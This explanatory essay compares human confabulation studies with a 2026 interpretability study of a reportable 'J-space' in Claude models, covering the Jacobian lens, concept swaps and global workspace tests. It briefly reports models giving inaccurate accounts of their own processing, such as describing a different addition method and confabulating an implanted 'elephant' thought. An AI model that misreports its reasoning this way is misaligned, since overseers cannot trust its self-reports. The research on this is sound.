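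The most striking wrong explanations come from *split-brain* patients, who have had the main connection between the two halves of the brain cut to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of them a chicken claw on the right, which only the left half of his brain could see, and a snowy scene on the left, which only the right half could see. When he chose matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel, which matched the snow, with his left. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In most people the left half controls speech, and his left half hadn't seen the snow.

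Gazzaniga attributes such explanations to an *interpreter* in the left half of the brain, which constantly looks for reasons for what the person does. The patient seems to have believed his answer, although the surgery had cut the speaking half of his brain off from the real reason. The case shows that people may make up a reason and believe it when they lack access to the real one, but it doesn't show how often people with intact brains lack that access.

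Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found similar errors in healthy people in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately on about 13 percent of these trials. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something, the rate was no more than 26 percent. Some people gave reasons that could apply only to the wrong face, such as liking its earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none.

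This effect, *choice blindness*, shows that people can construct an explanation from whatever is in front of them. Participants gave equally confident and detailed reasons whether or not there had been a switch, so confidence and detail are poor signs that an explanation is true. But a choice between two strangers' faces matters little, and people may have forgotten which one they picked. Someone can make a choice for conscious reasons and still forget it a few seconds later.

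### Reports made during a task

In all these cases, people had to explain the cause of something they had already done. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people do much better when they report what they are thinking while they think it. In a *think-aloud protocol*, a person says whatever comes to mind during a task, without explaining it. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 might say "four times six is 24, carry the two", then "144", and later "720" and "864".

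Researchers can check such reports against other evidence. If someone goes through those steps, problems with more steps should take longer, and an early mistake should lead to a predictable wrong answer. Ericsson and Simon found good agreement of this kind in many tasks. They didn't claim that people can report everything. The person can say "four times six is 24" but not how the 24 came to mind, and steps that have become automatic with practice may not appear in the report.

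Thinking aloud could also change the thinking it is meant to reveal. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best examined this in 2011 by combining 94 studies that compared people who talked during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people did, although it often slowed them down. Asking people to explain their thinking did change their performance, usually for the better.

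People may not always be bad at reporting causes, either. In 2025, Adam Morris and colleagues had people make many choices between options with several features, such as homes to rent. They estimated from the choices how much each feature had mattered to each person, then asked the people themselves. Their answers matched the estimates fairly well. Unlike the shoppers with the stockings, these people were weighing features they knew were relevant, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

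### Why wrong explanations don't prove the strong reading

*Confabulation* is giving a false explanation without intending to deceive. A language model makes a similar error when it adds two numbers by one method and describes another. Some people conclude from human confabulation that conscious thought is a story the brain makes up after the actual thinking is done.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because people can be wrong about what caused a thought even when the thought caused their action. Suppose a shopper consciously judges the fourth pair of stockings to be the softest and buys it for that reason. The shopper is wrong to deny that position mattered, but would have chosen differently without the conscious judgement. The people in Maier's experiment didn't know where the idea of a pendulum came from, but they could still use it to work out that they needed a weight.

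Accurate reports don't refute the strong reading either. A radio commentator can describe a football match perfectly without affecting the score, and someone thinking aloud could describe a calculation in the same way. Testing whether conscious thinking has any effect requires an experiment that changes what people consciously think and then looks for a difference in what they do.

In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues and secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. People corrected only about half of the changes. Some had only to confirm their altered answers, while others also had to give arguments for them. A week later, both groups' opinions had shifted towards the altered answers, but considerably more so among those who had given arguments. A second experiment, with 232 people, had the same result.

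The arguments were confabulations, since they defended opinions that the people hadn't expressed, but making them changed what people believed afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a conscious explanation is only a report. A defender of the strong reading could still say that unconsciously composing the arguments changed people's opinions, and that being conscious of the arguments added nothing.

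## The small part of a language model's activity that it can report

Researchers can read and overwrite every number a language model computes. This lets them do something close to an experiment that nobody can do on a person, which is to change one conscious thought, leave the rest of the brain alone and see whether the conclusion changes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried this on Anthropic's Claude models. They first looked for internal states that a model can put into words, then tested whether the model also uses those states to reason. Their comparison with people is about access consciousness, and they take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

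### The Jacobian lens

Someone asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has may say only "eight", but could also mention the spider if asked. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, looks for words that a language model could mention in this sense. It reads which tokens an activation disposes the model to say, now or later, on average over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues build one for each layer and apply it in four steps:

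1. They run the model on a text and record the activations in that layer.
2. They calculate how a tiny change in each number of an activation would alter the model's final vector, at the same position and at later ones. These effects form a table, the *Jacobian*.
3. They average the tables over the positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.
4. To read a new activation, they multiply it by the average table and score the result against every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with its real final vector.

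In symbols, *h*ₜ is the activation at position *t*, and *z*ₛ is the final vector at position *s*:

- *J* = the average of ∂*z*ₛ/∂*h*ₜ over all texts and all pairs of positions with *s* ≥ *t*
- lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

*W* is the matrix the model uses to score tokens, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" is the standard formula that turns scores into probabilities.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Raising the first by 0.01 changes the final vector by (0.02, −0.01), and raising the second by 0.01 changes it by (0, 0.03). Per unit, the effects are (2, −1) and (0, 3). For the activation (1, 2), the lens estimates a final vector of 1 × (2, −1) + 2 × (0, 3) = (2, 5) without running the remaining layers. The estimate is rough because those layers' real effects aren't proportional to the size of the change.

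Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the averaging the "conceptual heart" of the method. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a direction in the activations stands for spiders, and a small push along it raises the scores of three words by these amounts:

| What the text asks for | "spider" | "eight" | "silk" |
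|---|---|---|---|
| The animal's name | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Its number of legs | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| What its web consists of | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the question about legs, the push mostly promotes "eight", so a Jacobian computed from that text alone would mislabel the direction. Averaging over many texts gives the label "spider" because the push promotes that word in every context. The other two effects would mostly disappear in an average over 1,000 ordinary texts, since few of them contain questions about legs or silk.

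An older method, the *logit lens*, scores the intermediate activation against the vocabulary without a Jacobian. It assumes that every layer uses the same directions for words as the last layer, which is roughly true near the end of a model but not earlier. A contributor on Hugging Face compared the two methods on a small open model with 34 layers, using the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers shown gave words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word in the next three layers, followed by "legs" and "claws".

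The *tuned lens* also uses one table per layer, but researchers train it to predict the model's actual output. It does this best of the three methods, and the J-lens does it worst. However, a method that predicts the output well tends to skip the steps before it. Gurnee and colleagues tried a question with the unspoken step "Mars" and the answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38 percent of the way through the network, while the J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. On such questions, removing J-lens directions from the activations changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding directions found by the other two methods. The J-lens directions therefore seem to be closer to the ones the model computes with.

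Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team studying how language models work internally, explains the difference between a trained predictor and a Jacobian in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). The predictor learns what usually accompanies a concept, including whatever later layers will work out from it, whereas the Jacobian measures what the model would become more likely to say if the activation contained very slightly more of the concept. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the average Jacobian mathematically to the best linear predictor and examines where the two differ.

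Averaging a function's slopes and fitting a line to it can give different results. For example, if *x* follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average slope of *x*³ and the slope of its best-fitting line are both 3. But if *x* is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, while the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. Activations aren't normally distributed either, so averaging slopes and fitting a predictor can give different directions.

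Nanda also reproduced the paper's main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and anyone can use Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* to try the method on open models. The method may not work on every model. A LessWrong post, *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that it failed on that much older and smaller model, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how their results depend on model size.

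### The J-space and the swap

The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in activation space. There are more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a mixture of all the directions could usually reproduce any activation, and being such a mixture would not distinguish one activation from another. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The *J-space* is the set of activations that these limited mixtures can produce. For example, in a plane with three directions and a limit of one at a time, the J-space would be three rays from the centre, and nearly every point would lie outside it.

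A real activation is almost never exactly in the J-space. The researchers split each activation into its J-space part, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and the rest. After subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, the J-space part accounted for at most about 10 percent of the variance in activations in the layers they measured.

They test what this part does by exchanging one concept for another. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). An activation with 3 of "spider", 0.5 of "ant" and a remainder of (0, 0, 2) adds up to (3.3, 0.4, 2). The *swap* trades the two amounts and leaves the remainder unchanged. The activation now has 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", so it equals (2.3, 2.4, 2).

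The swap has to correct for the overlap between the two directions. Multiplying the activation by the "spider" direction gives 3.3 instead of 3, because the result also includes part of "ant". Smolensky's exact unbinding vectors remove the same error, and the researchers use a similar calculation.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the text nor the answer, but the J-lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's activity at every position, Claude's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

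### What the model reports

Claude's reports also follow the contents of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues asked it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer", and Claude named soccer. When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", Claude named rugby. They found similar effects across 14 categories.

These results are less surprising than they look, because the method selects directions for their effect on what the model says. A more informative test is whether the same concept could influence the report from outside the J-space. The researchers recorded Claude's activations after requests such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. This gave a fuller representation of each concept, with only 6 to 7 percent of its variance in the J-space. They then swapped the parts inside and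 outside the J-space separately, at equal strength.

The new item became one of Claude's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials with the J-space part, compared with 5 percent with the rest of the representation. The smaller effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents at their normal values. So the rest of the representation seems to have affected the report only when later layers used it to write the new concept into the J-space.

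In another experiment, the researchers told Claude that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. While Claude was reading the question, they added the J-lens direction for one of 100 concepts, such as "lightning". Claude reported the right concept in most trials. It didn't say the word earlier in its reply, so the direction makes the concept available when Claude has to report one, rather than simply forcing it to say the word.

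The same experiment produced a false report that resembles human confabulation. The researchers implanted no thought, but they made Claude begin its answer by claiming to have detected one. Claude's most likely next word was "elephant", which the J-lens had already shown while Claude was reading the question. The report matched something in the J-space but was wrong about how that content got there.

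### Holding a concept in mind

People can think about oranges while copying a sentence about something else. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon", along with words for the mental task, such as "imagine" and "thinking". When they asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the J-lens showed "nine" in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. Only the sentence about the painting appeared in the output.

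This is weaker evidence of deliberate control than it seems, because merely mentioning the concept, without any instruction to think about it, was almost as effective. Telling Claude not to think about the concept left it in the J-space about as often as mentioning it did, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Telling Claude that the concept was irrelevant to the task made it appear there much less often than mentioning it did. So instructions can change what is in the J-space, but the effect depends heavily on their wording.

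A separate test suggests that instructions affect the J-space more than the rest of the activations. The researchers showed Claude JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens, but a measure outside the J-space of whether the code was in Python stayed close to normal, although real Python code changed it strongly. The same pattern appeared when they asked Claude to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, and in two other tests. The model could therefore represent "Python" without processing the code as if it were Python.

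### Unspoken steps in reasoning

Answering the question about the spider's legs takes two steps, and the swap shows that the result of the first affects the second. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 50 questions of the same kind, swapping the unspoken concept for a random alternative. The answer changed to match the new concept in 70 percent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

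A simpler explanation involves no reasoning. The direction for "spider" may contain a little of "eight", as in the invented table above, and the direction for "ant" a little of "six". The swap would then change the answer directly. Nanda discusses a similar possibility for the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and produce "Paris" without first identifying France.

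Swaps of the unspoken concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, such as "eight" for "six". This fits a process that finds the animal first and the number later. If either of the simpler explanations were right, both kinds of swap should work in the same layers. However, Nanda found that the two kinds worked about equally well on some prompts in Qwen, so those explanations may be right in some cases.

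Arithmetic provides a stronger test. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens on Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers replaced different intermediate results with the same number:

| Change in the J-space | New top answer | Calculation it matches |
|---|---|---|
| 42 becomes 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 becomes 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

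The answer depended on which result the direction for 63 replaced, so the remaining steps must have operated on the new number. If the direction had merely contained some of the answer 70, it should have promoted 70 in both of the first two cases.

In the first addition, however, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, and 21 appeared in the J-space already calculated. Similarly, people can use the 270 in mental arithmetic without knowing how it came to mind.

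Claude can also use the J-space to plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", it planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space at every position, Claude ended the line with "morning light", so the change affected the wording even before the rhyme. In another test, Claude had chosen A in a simple game and learned that the result made it either happy or sad. Before its next choice, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch". Swapping these words reversed the choice in both cases, even though Claude answered with a single letter, without mentioning either strategy.

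All these swaps use J-lens directions, so they don't show whether concepts outside the J-space could do the same work. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers therefore made a separate representation of each unspoken concept. They averaged the activations from different texts that implied it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. Only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance of a typical representation was in the J-space. They swapped each part separately, as they had done for reports:

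| What they swapped | New item among the top five reports | Two-step answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the full representation | 59% | 61% |
| Rest of the representation | 5% | 28% |
| Rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

On two-step questions, the J-space part changed the answer about as often as the J-lens directions did. The remaining part changed it in 28 percent of trials, but in only 6 percent when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed, so most of its effect passed through the J-space.

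The last test is somewhat less decisive than its 6 percent suggests, because holding the J-space fixed also keeps the original concept there. For example, the J-space may still contain "spider" while the rest of the activations point to "ant". The result shows that "spider" usually prevails when the two conflict, but the rest of the activations might contribute more if the J-space didn't contain a conflicting concept.

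### One swap, many questions

If a concept in the J-space is available for general use, the same swap should change the answers to very different questions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, Claude answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds that the currency changed to the yuan.

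The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and numbers, with four kinds of question for each. The top answer changed to the right one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

The overall figure combines very different results across categories. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for numbers, with months and animals in between. Excluding countries, it worked in only 34 of 144 trials. So the evidence that many processes can use the same concept is excellent for countries but patchy for the other categories.

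Most of the failures involved concepts that appeared only weakly in the J-lens before the swap. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or it may use them in a form that the J-lens doesn't capture. The arithmetic experiment suggests that numbers do sometimes enter the J-space, but the numbers in that experiment were results the model had to carry from one step to the next, while here they were already in the question.

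The J-lens also has directions only for single tokens. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so swapping one fragment may do little. The researchers built a version for longer words, using passages that lead up to those words. They asked Claude about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and used this version to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" in its activations. Claude's answer changed from Russian to German. Swapping only the opening fragments of the names had failed. Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and flag others wrongly, and thinks these errors matter more for changing activations than for reading them. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

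### What the model does outside the J-space

Much of what a language model does doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and other languages, without naming the language, and swapped the language represented in the J-space for another. When they changed "Spanish" to "French", Claude identified the passage as French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

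The J-lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so a concept can be in the J-space without affecting the answer, and reading the lens is not enough to establish what the model is using. The researchers also made the swap only in the question and left the passage in Spanish. A model can continue a text by matching the words already there, without a separate label for the language.

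Line length provides a case where the information isn't normally in the J-space at all. Language models keep track of how many characters are in a line so that they can break lines at the right width. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 11 passages with regular line breaks and three different tasks. In the example they describe, the results were:

| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Answer | Answer after changing counts in the 40s to the 60s |
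|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right width | No change |
| Give the length of a line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F (for "forty-six") | S |

The J-lens showed the most numbers in the last task, although Claude never had to write a number. So numbers seem to enter the J-space when the model needs the line length for something other than its usual purpose, not just because it is about to say them.

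Similarly, Claude could correctly continue a sentence with an adjective without "adjective" appearing in the J-lens. "Adjective" did appear when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next. They don't know what mechanism brings information into the J-space when a question requires it.

They also tried to suppress the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active J-lens directions from the activations at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Claude still wrote fluently, and its scores barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage. But with the strongest version of the suppression, its score on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. It also did worse than an intact Claude Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets.

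Despite these results, the spared tasks may still make some use of the J-space. Nanda points out that removing a J-lens direction removes only part of the concept, and what remains may be enough for an easy task. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't say in advance which tasks will need the J-space. It is easy to see why a two-step question would, but less obvious why translation would get worse when finding an answer in a passage doesn't. They call the spared tasks "automatic", but acknowledge that the word fits only partly.

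Removing the ten directions in a narrower band of layers also changed how Claude described its own experience. Its descriptions stayed fluent but became much more mechanical. The same thing happened when it described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, whether the writing is about Claude or someone else, so the change is weak evidence that Claude had been reporting real experiences.

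### Why a tenth of the variance isn't a tenth of the thinking

Anthropic's summary describes the J-space as less than a tenth of the model's overall activity. That figure is a share of variance, which measures how much the numbers in the activations vary. A small variation can make a large difference, so it doesn't follow that at least 90 percent of the model's thinking is unreportable.

Suppose an activation contains two unrelated numbers. The first is either 10 or −10 and records the position in a line. The second is either 1 or −1 and records the answer to a yes-or-no question. Their variances are 100 and 1, so the second accounts for only about 1 percent of the total variance. But the network needs only the second number to answer every question correctly, and without it can only guess.

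Variance also uses squares, which makes small parts look smaller. If an activation's J-space part is perpendicular to the rest and accounts for 10 percent of the activation's squared length, it is about 32 percent as long as the whole activation.

The percentage also depends on the method. The J-lens misses concepts that no single token expresses, so it probably underestimates how much the model could report. Gurnee and colleagues also trained another model to describe Claude Haiku 4.5's activations in short phrases. These descriptions accounted for 31 percent of the variance, but the activations were rescaled, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the 10 percent.

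Experiments that changed or removed parts of the activations give better evidence of what each part contributes. They show that the J-space matters far more for two-step questions than you would expect from its share of the variance, and that the other 90 percent supports grammar, line breaks and much ordinary prediction. These contributions have no common unit, so we can't use them to calculate what percentage of thinking is unconscious.

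### A scoreboard or part of the game

Anthropic compares a J-space that only reported decisions to a scoreboard, where changing the number doesn't change who is winning. If the J-space worked like this, Claude would still have answered 8 after the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant".

The swap changes one intermediate result and leaves almost everything else as it was, unlike a phone call that interrupts someone's mental arithmetic. If reportable content in Claude corresponds to conscious content in people, this finding counts against the strong reading. It fits the weak reading well, because the J-space holds a small selection of what the model computes, and later steps use that selection.

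Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Claude to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing the direction for some other country had a much smaller effect. In those layers, the model was using the concept to avoid saying the word, not merely to report it.

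A defender of the strong reading could answer that the J-space is the wrong thing to compare with conscious thought, because its contents are vectors and the words in a J-lens readout are labels that the researchers' method attaches to them. If the model's written words are the real counterpart of conscious thoughts, then "spider" was part of the unconscious computation, and the experiments show only that unconscious vectors cause other vectors. But this reply implies that a thought is conscious only once someone expresses it. People can be conscious of the 270 without saying it aloud, and the J-space resembles that unspoken 270 more closely than a written word does.

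A harder objection to answer is that being *reportable* might have no effect, even if the reportable vectors do. The swaps change which concept is in the J-space, but they don't compare two concepts that differ only in whether the model can report them. Experiments with masked digits have a similar problem, since masking weakens the signal as well as removing awareness. The split between the two parts of a representation comes closest to such a comparison. In Claude, a concept affected reasoning much more when it was in a form that the model could also report, but that form may differ from the rest of the representation in other ways.

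These experiments don't show that people's conscious thoughts work like the J-space. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so it may be especially likely to reason in a form that is easy to turn into words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a system that can act in other ways might have a less verbal workspace, and they predict that the workspace of a model that generates images could develop a visual part.

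## Whether the language model has a global workspace

A small part of Claude's activity is both reportable and useful for reasoning, but that alone doesn't make it a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, contents enter the workspace all at once or not at all, and only a few fit at a time. The workspace makes them available to many specialised processes, and recurrent loops keep them active. A model could reason with reportable vectors without having any of these properties.

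In *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026) derived six criteria from the theory and applied them to GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They found at most partial evidence of a workspace in the models themselves, and stronger evidence when a product adds memory and tools. In their view, strong evidence would include experiments in which changing the contents of a suspected workspace alters several abilities. Six months later, Gurnee and colleagues published experiments of this kind on Claude and also tested whether the J-space has the structure of a workspace.

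### Settling on one interpretation

Ignition, the all-or-none spread of activity in the brain, was the hardest property to look for. Gurnee and colleagues tried to find something similar in Claude by replacing the vector it looks up for a word with a blend of the vectors for two countries, such as 60 percent "France" and 40 percent "Spain". They put blends of 16 pairs of countries into 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and varied the proportions from all of one country to all of the other.

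At each layer, they measured where the activation lay on the line between the two pure cases. Suppose pure Spain gives the activation (1, 2) and pure France gives (5, 5). Their difference is (4, 3), whose squared length is 25. A blend that gives (1.8, 2.6) differs from Spain by (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the matching numbers in the two differences and adding the products gives 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5. Dividing this by 25 gives 0.2, so the blend's activation is a fifth of the way from Spain to France.

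In the early layers, this share rose smoothly with the proportion of the second country. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched sharply at a threshold. The most ambiguous blends came out as one country in some sentences and the other in others. The sharp switch begins at about the depth where the J-lens starts to show meaningful words, even though the measurement doesn't use the lens.

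In the first draft of their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache listed ignition as missing from the model, and they later added this result as partial evidence for it. One important difference from ignition in the brain is that the blends test which of two strong contents wins, whereas experiments with masked words test whether a weak content enters the workspace at all. They suggest showing a model an image at increasing contrast to see whether its J-space contents switch on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually.

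The sharp choice also appears in the whole activation, most of which lies outside the J-space, although the J-space part becomes sharp somewhat sooner. The result may therefore show how the network resolves ambiguity in general rather than how contents enter a workspace.

In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) looked for sharp transitions in open models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). At each layer, Rahbar trained a simple classifier to detect something about a sentence, such as whether it was grammatical, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the classifiers' accuracy across layers. The curves were steeper on average for standard transformers (130) than for state-space models (69), which have no attention. This fits the idea that attention helps to broadcast information.

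However, Rahbar's formula gives the width of a transition, in layers, as 4.39 divided by the steepness. The two averages therefore correspond to widths of about 0.03 and 0.06 of a layer, which can't be told apart with one measurement per layer. Steepness also didn't increase with model size or input clarity, as Rahbar had predicted it would. The experiment on blended countries is better evidence because, like experiments on ignition in people, it measures how sharply the response changes as the input changes. Rahbar's steepness instead measures how sharply accuracy changes from one layer to the next.

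### How many ideas fit at once

Gurnee and colleagues estimated the J-space's capacity by rebuilding activations from J-lens directions and counting how many they could use before another one helped no more than a random direction. The count was typically about 25 in the middle layers. This is more than the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory, but one idea can activate many J-lens directions. After Claude read the single word "shark", for example, the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean".

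The researchers therefore gave Claude lists of 80 words and checked, at each comma, which of the words ranked among the lens's top 25 in any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present, however long the list became, and only one or two were present at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present after only the first few items, including words Claude hadn't reached yet, so it was apparently representing the category rather than remembering the list. If the list then changed to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

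This looks like the limited capacity the theory predicts, but dropping a concept has much milder consequences for a model than for a person. After "shark" drops out of the J-space, Claude can still use attention to retrieve information from the activations at the position where it read the word. People have no complete record of what they were thinking a minute ago. The limit therefore applies to what the J-space holds at one position in the text, not to everything the model can still use.

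The count of six may also be too low. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, point out in their commentary that the lens can miss concepts that no single token expresses.

Interference between tasks would be another sign of a shared, limited resource. Claude could keep two concepts in the J-space at the same position, but it had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept in mind. Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss in performance as moderate and say it is still unclear whether Claude's limits resemble people's.

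### Reaching the rest of the network

Information in a transformer can spread from layer to layer at one position, or from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues looked for broadcasting in both directions.

For the first, they fed single directions into the step that transforms each position separately, and compared the size of the output with that for random directions. Before the middle layers, J-lens directions had about the same effect as random ones. In the middle layers, their effect was up to about ten times that of random directions. The directions that individual neurons write stayed close to the random level in every layer. This measure is rough because a direction normally arrives mixed with many others.

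For the second, they examined *attention heads*, the separate parts of an attention step that each copy information between positions in their own way. They looked for heads that copied J-lens directions strongly without confusing them with one another, and switched off the best 1 percent in the middle layers. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in those layers.

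| Effect | Best 1 percent of heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lens's top 25 words that remained, in the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |
| Reports of an implanted concept (54% with all heads on) | 9% | No drop |

The large drop in reports, with little change in ordinary prediction, is good evidence that a few heads carry reportable content from one position to another. It is weaker evidence of a global broadcast. Claude read the implanted concept at one position and reported it at a later one, so any head that moved the concept between them would have been necessary for the report, even if nothing else used the concept. Butlin and colleagues add that the researchers chose the heads by average scores, so the heads may carry only fragments of the J-space. Swapping France for China changed the answers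 to several kinds of question, which is more direct evidence of broad use, although such swaps were much less reliable for concepts other than countries.

### Modules and loops

In Baars's theatre, the audience consists of specialist modules that work separately until the workspace connects them. Gurnee and colleagues report finding no evidence of such modules in Claude. A transformer may not need anything to connect its parts, because every layer already reads from and adds to the same residual stream. Butlin and colleagues also question what "global" would mean here. In the theory, a global broadcast goes to every module, so the word has no exact meaning in a system without clear modules.

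A standard transformer also lacks the brain's recurrent loops, since each activation passes through the layers once. This makes little difference for short calculations, because a loop that applies the same operation three times gives the same result as three layers that each apply it once. But the network has a fixed number of layers, and after the last one it can continue a line of thought only by writing a token and starting again. Dehaene and Naccache add that the model is inactive without input, whereas a brain at rest produces patterns of activity that change under sleep and anaesthesia.

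Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested the importance of loops on two small looped models. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn, in this experiment, ran a block of four layers 16 times. In both models, Wang and Reid found contents that the lens could read, and changing those contents affected the answers. But neither model seemed to sustain its contents in the way the theory describes. Ouro rebuilt them on every pass, so the original content came back unless the researchers repeated their change on each remaining pass. Huginn's contents lasted through all 16 passes, but only because the model kept recomputing them from the input, which it receives again on each pass.

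These results suggest that the J-space's main functions don't require loops, and that loops alone don't produce self-sustaining activity. The two models also show that reportability covers more than one ability. When Wang and Reid changed something Huginn had computed itself, its report changed 98 percent of the time, but it never reported an implanted concept in 97 attempts. Ouro could report implanted concepts, possibly because its developers had trained it to produce a readable result at the end of every pass.

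There is also preliminary evidence that the J-space helps Claude bridge a delay. Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test based on conditioning experiments, in which people and other animals seem to need awareness to connect two events separated by a second or two. In Claude's version, the first word of a sequence determined the last. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Removing J-space content impaired Claude's predictions of the last word when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent.

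### Whether the lens finds only what it looks for

Some of this evidence may be circular. The J-lens picks out directions that, on average, affect the model's current or later output. A direction can only do this by affecting later layers, so J-lens directions are bound to influence those layers more than random directions do. Butlin and colleagues think this alone could explain why the network amplifies J-lens directions, even if the directions have little else in common.

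Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens directions with a rotated set, in which the angles between directions are the same but every direction is different. Attention heads copied the rotated set much less well, so the angles don't explain why the heads copy the J-lens directions better. But the comparison doesn't answer the objection, because rotating the directions also removes their connection to the model's output.

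Other results are harder to explain as circular. The experiment with blended countries showed a change at the same depth without using the lens. Nanda notes in his commentary that the intermediate results in arithmetic also appeared in the same layers when the researchers represented them with averaged activations instead of J-lens directions. The lens's design also doesn't explain why replacing "Spanish" with "French" changes the author Claude names but leaves it writing fluent Spanish. If the directions had large effects on all output, both the author and the language should have changed.

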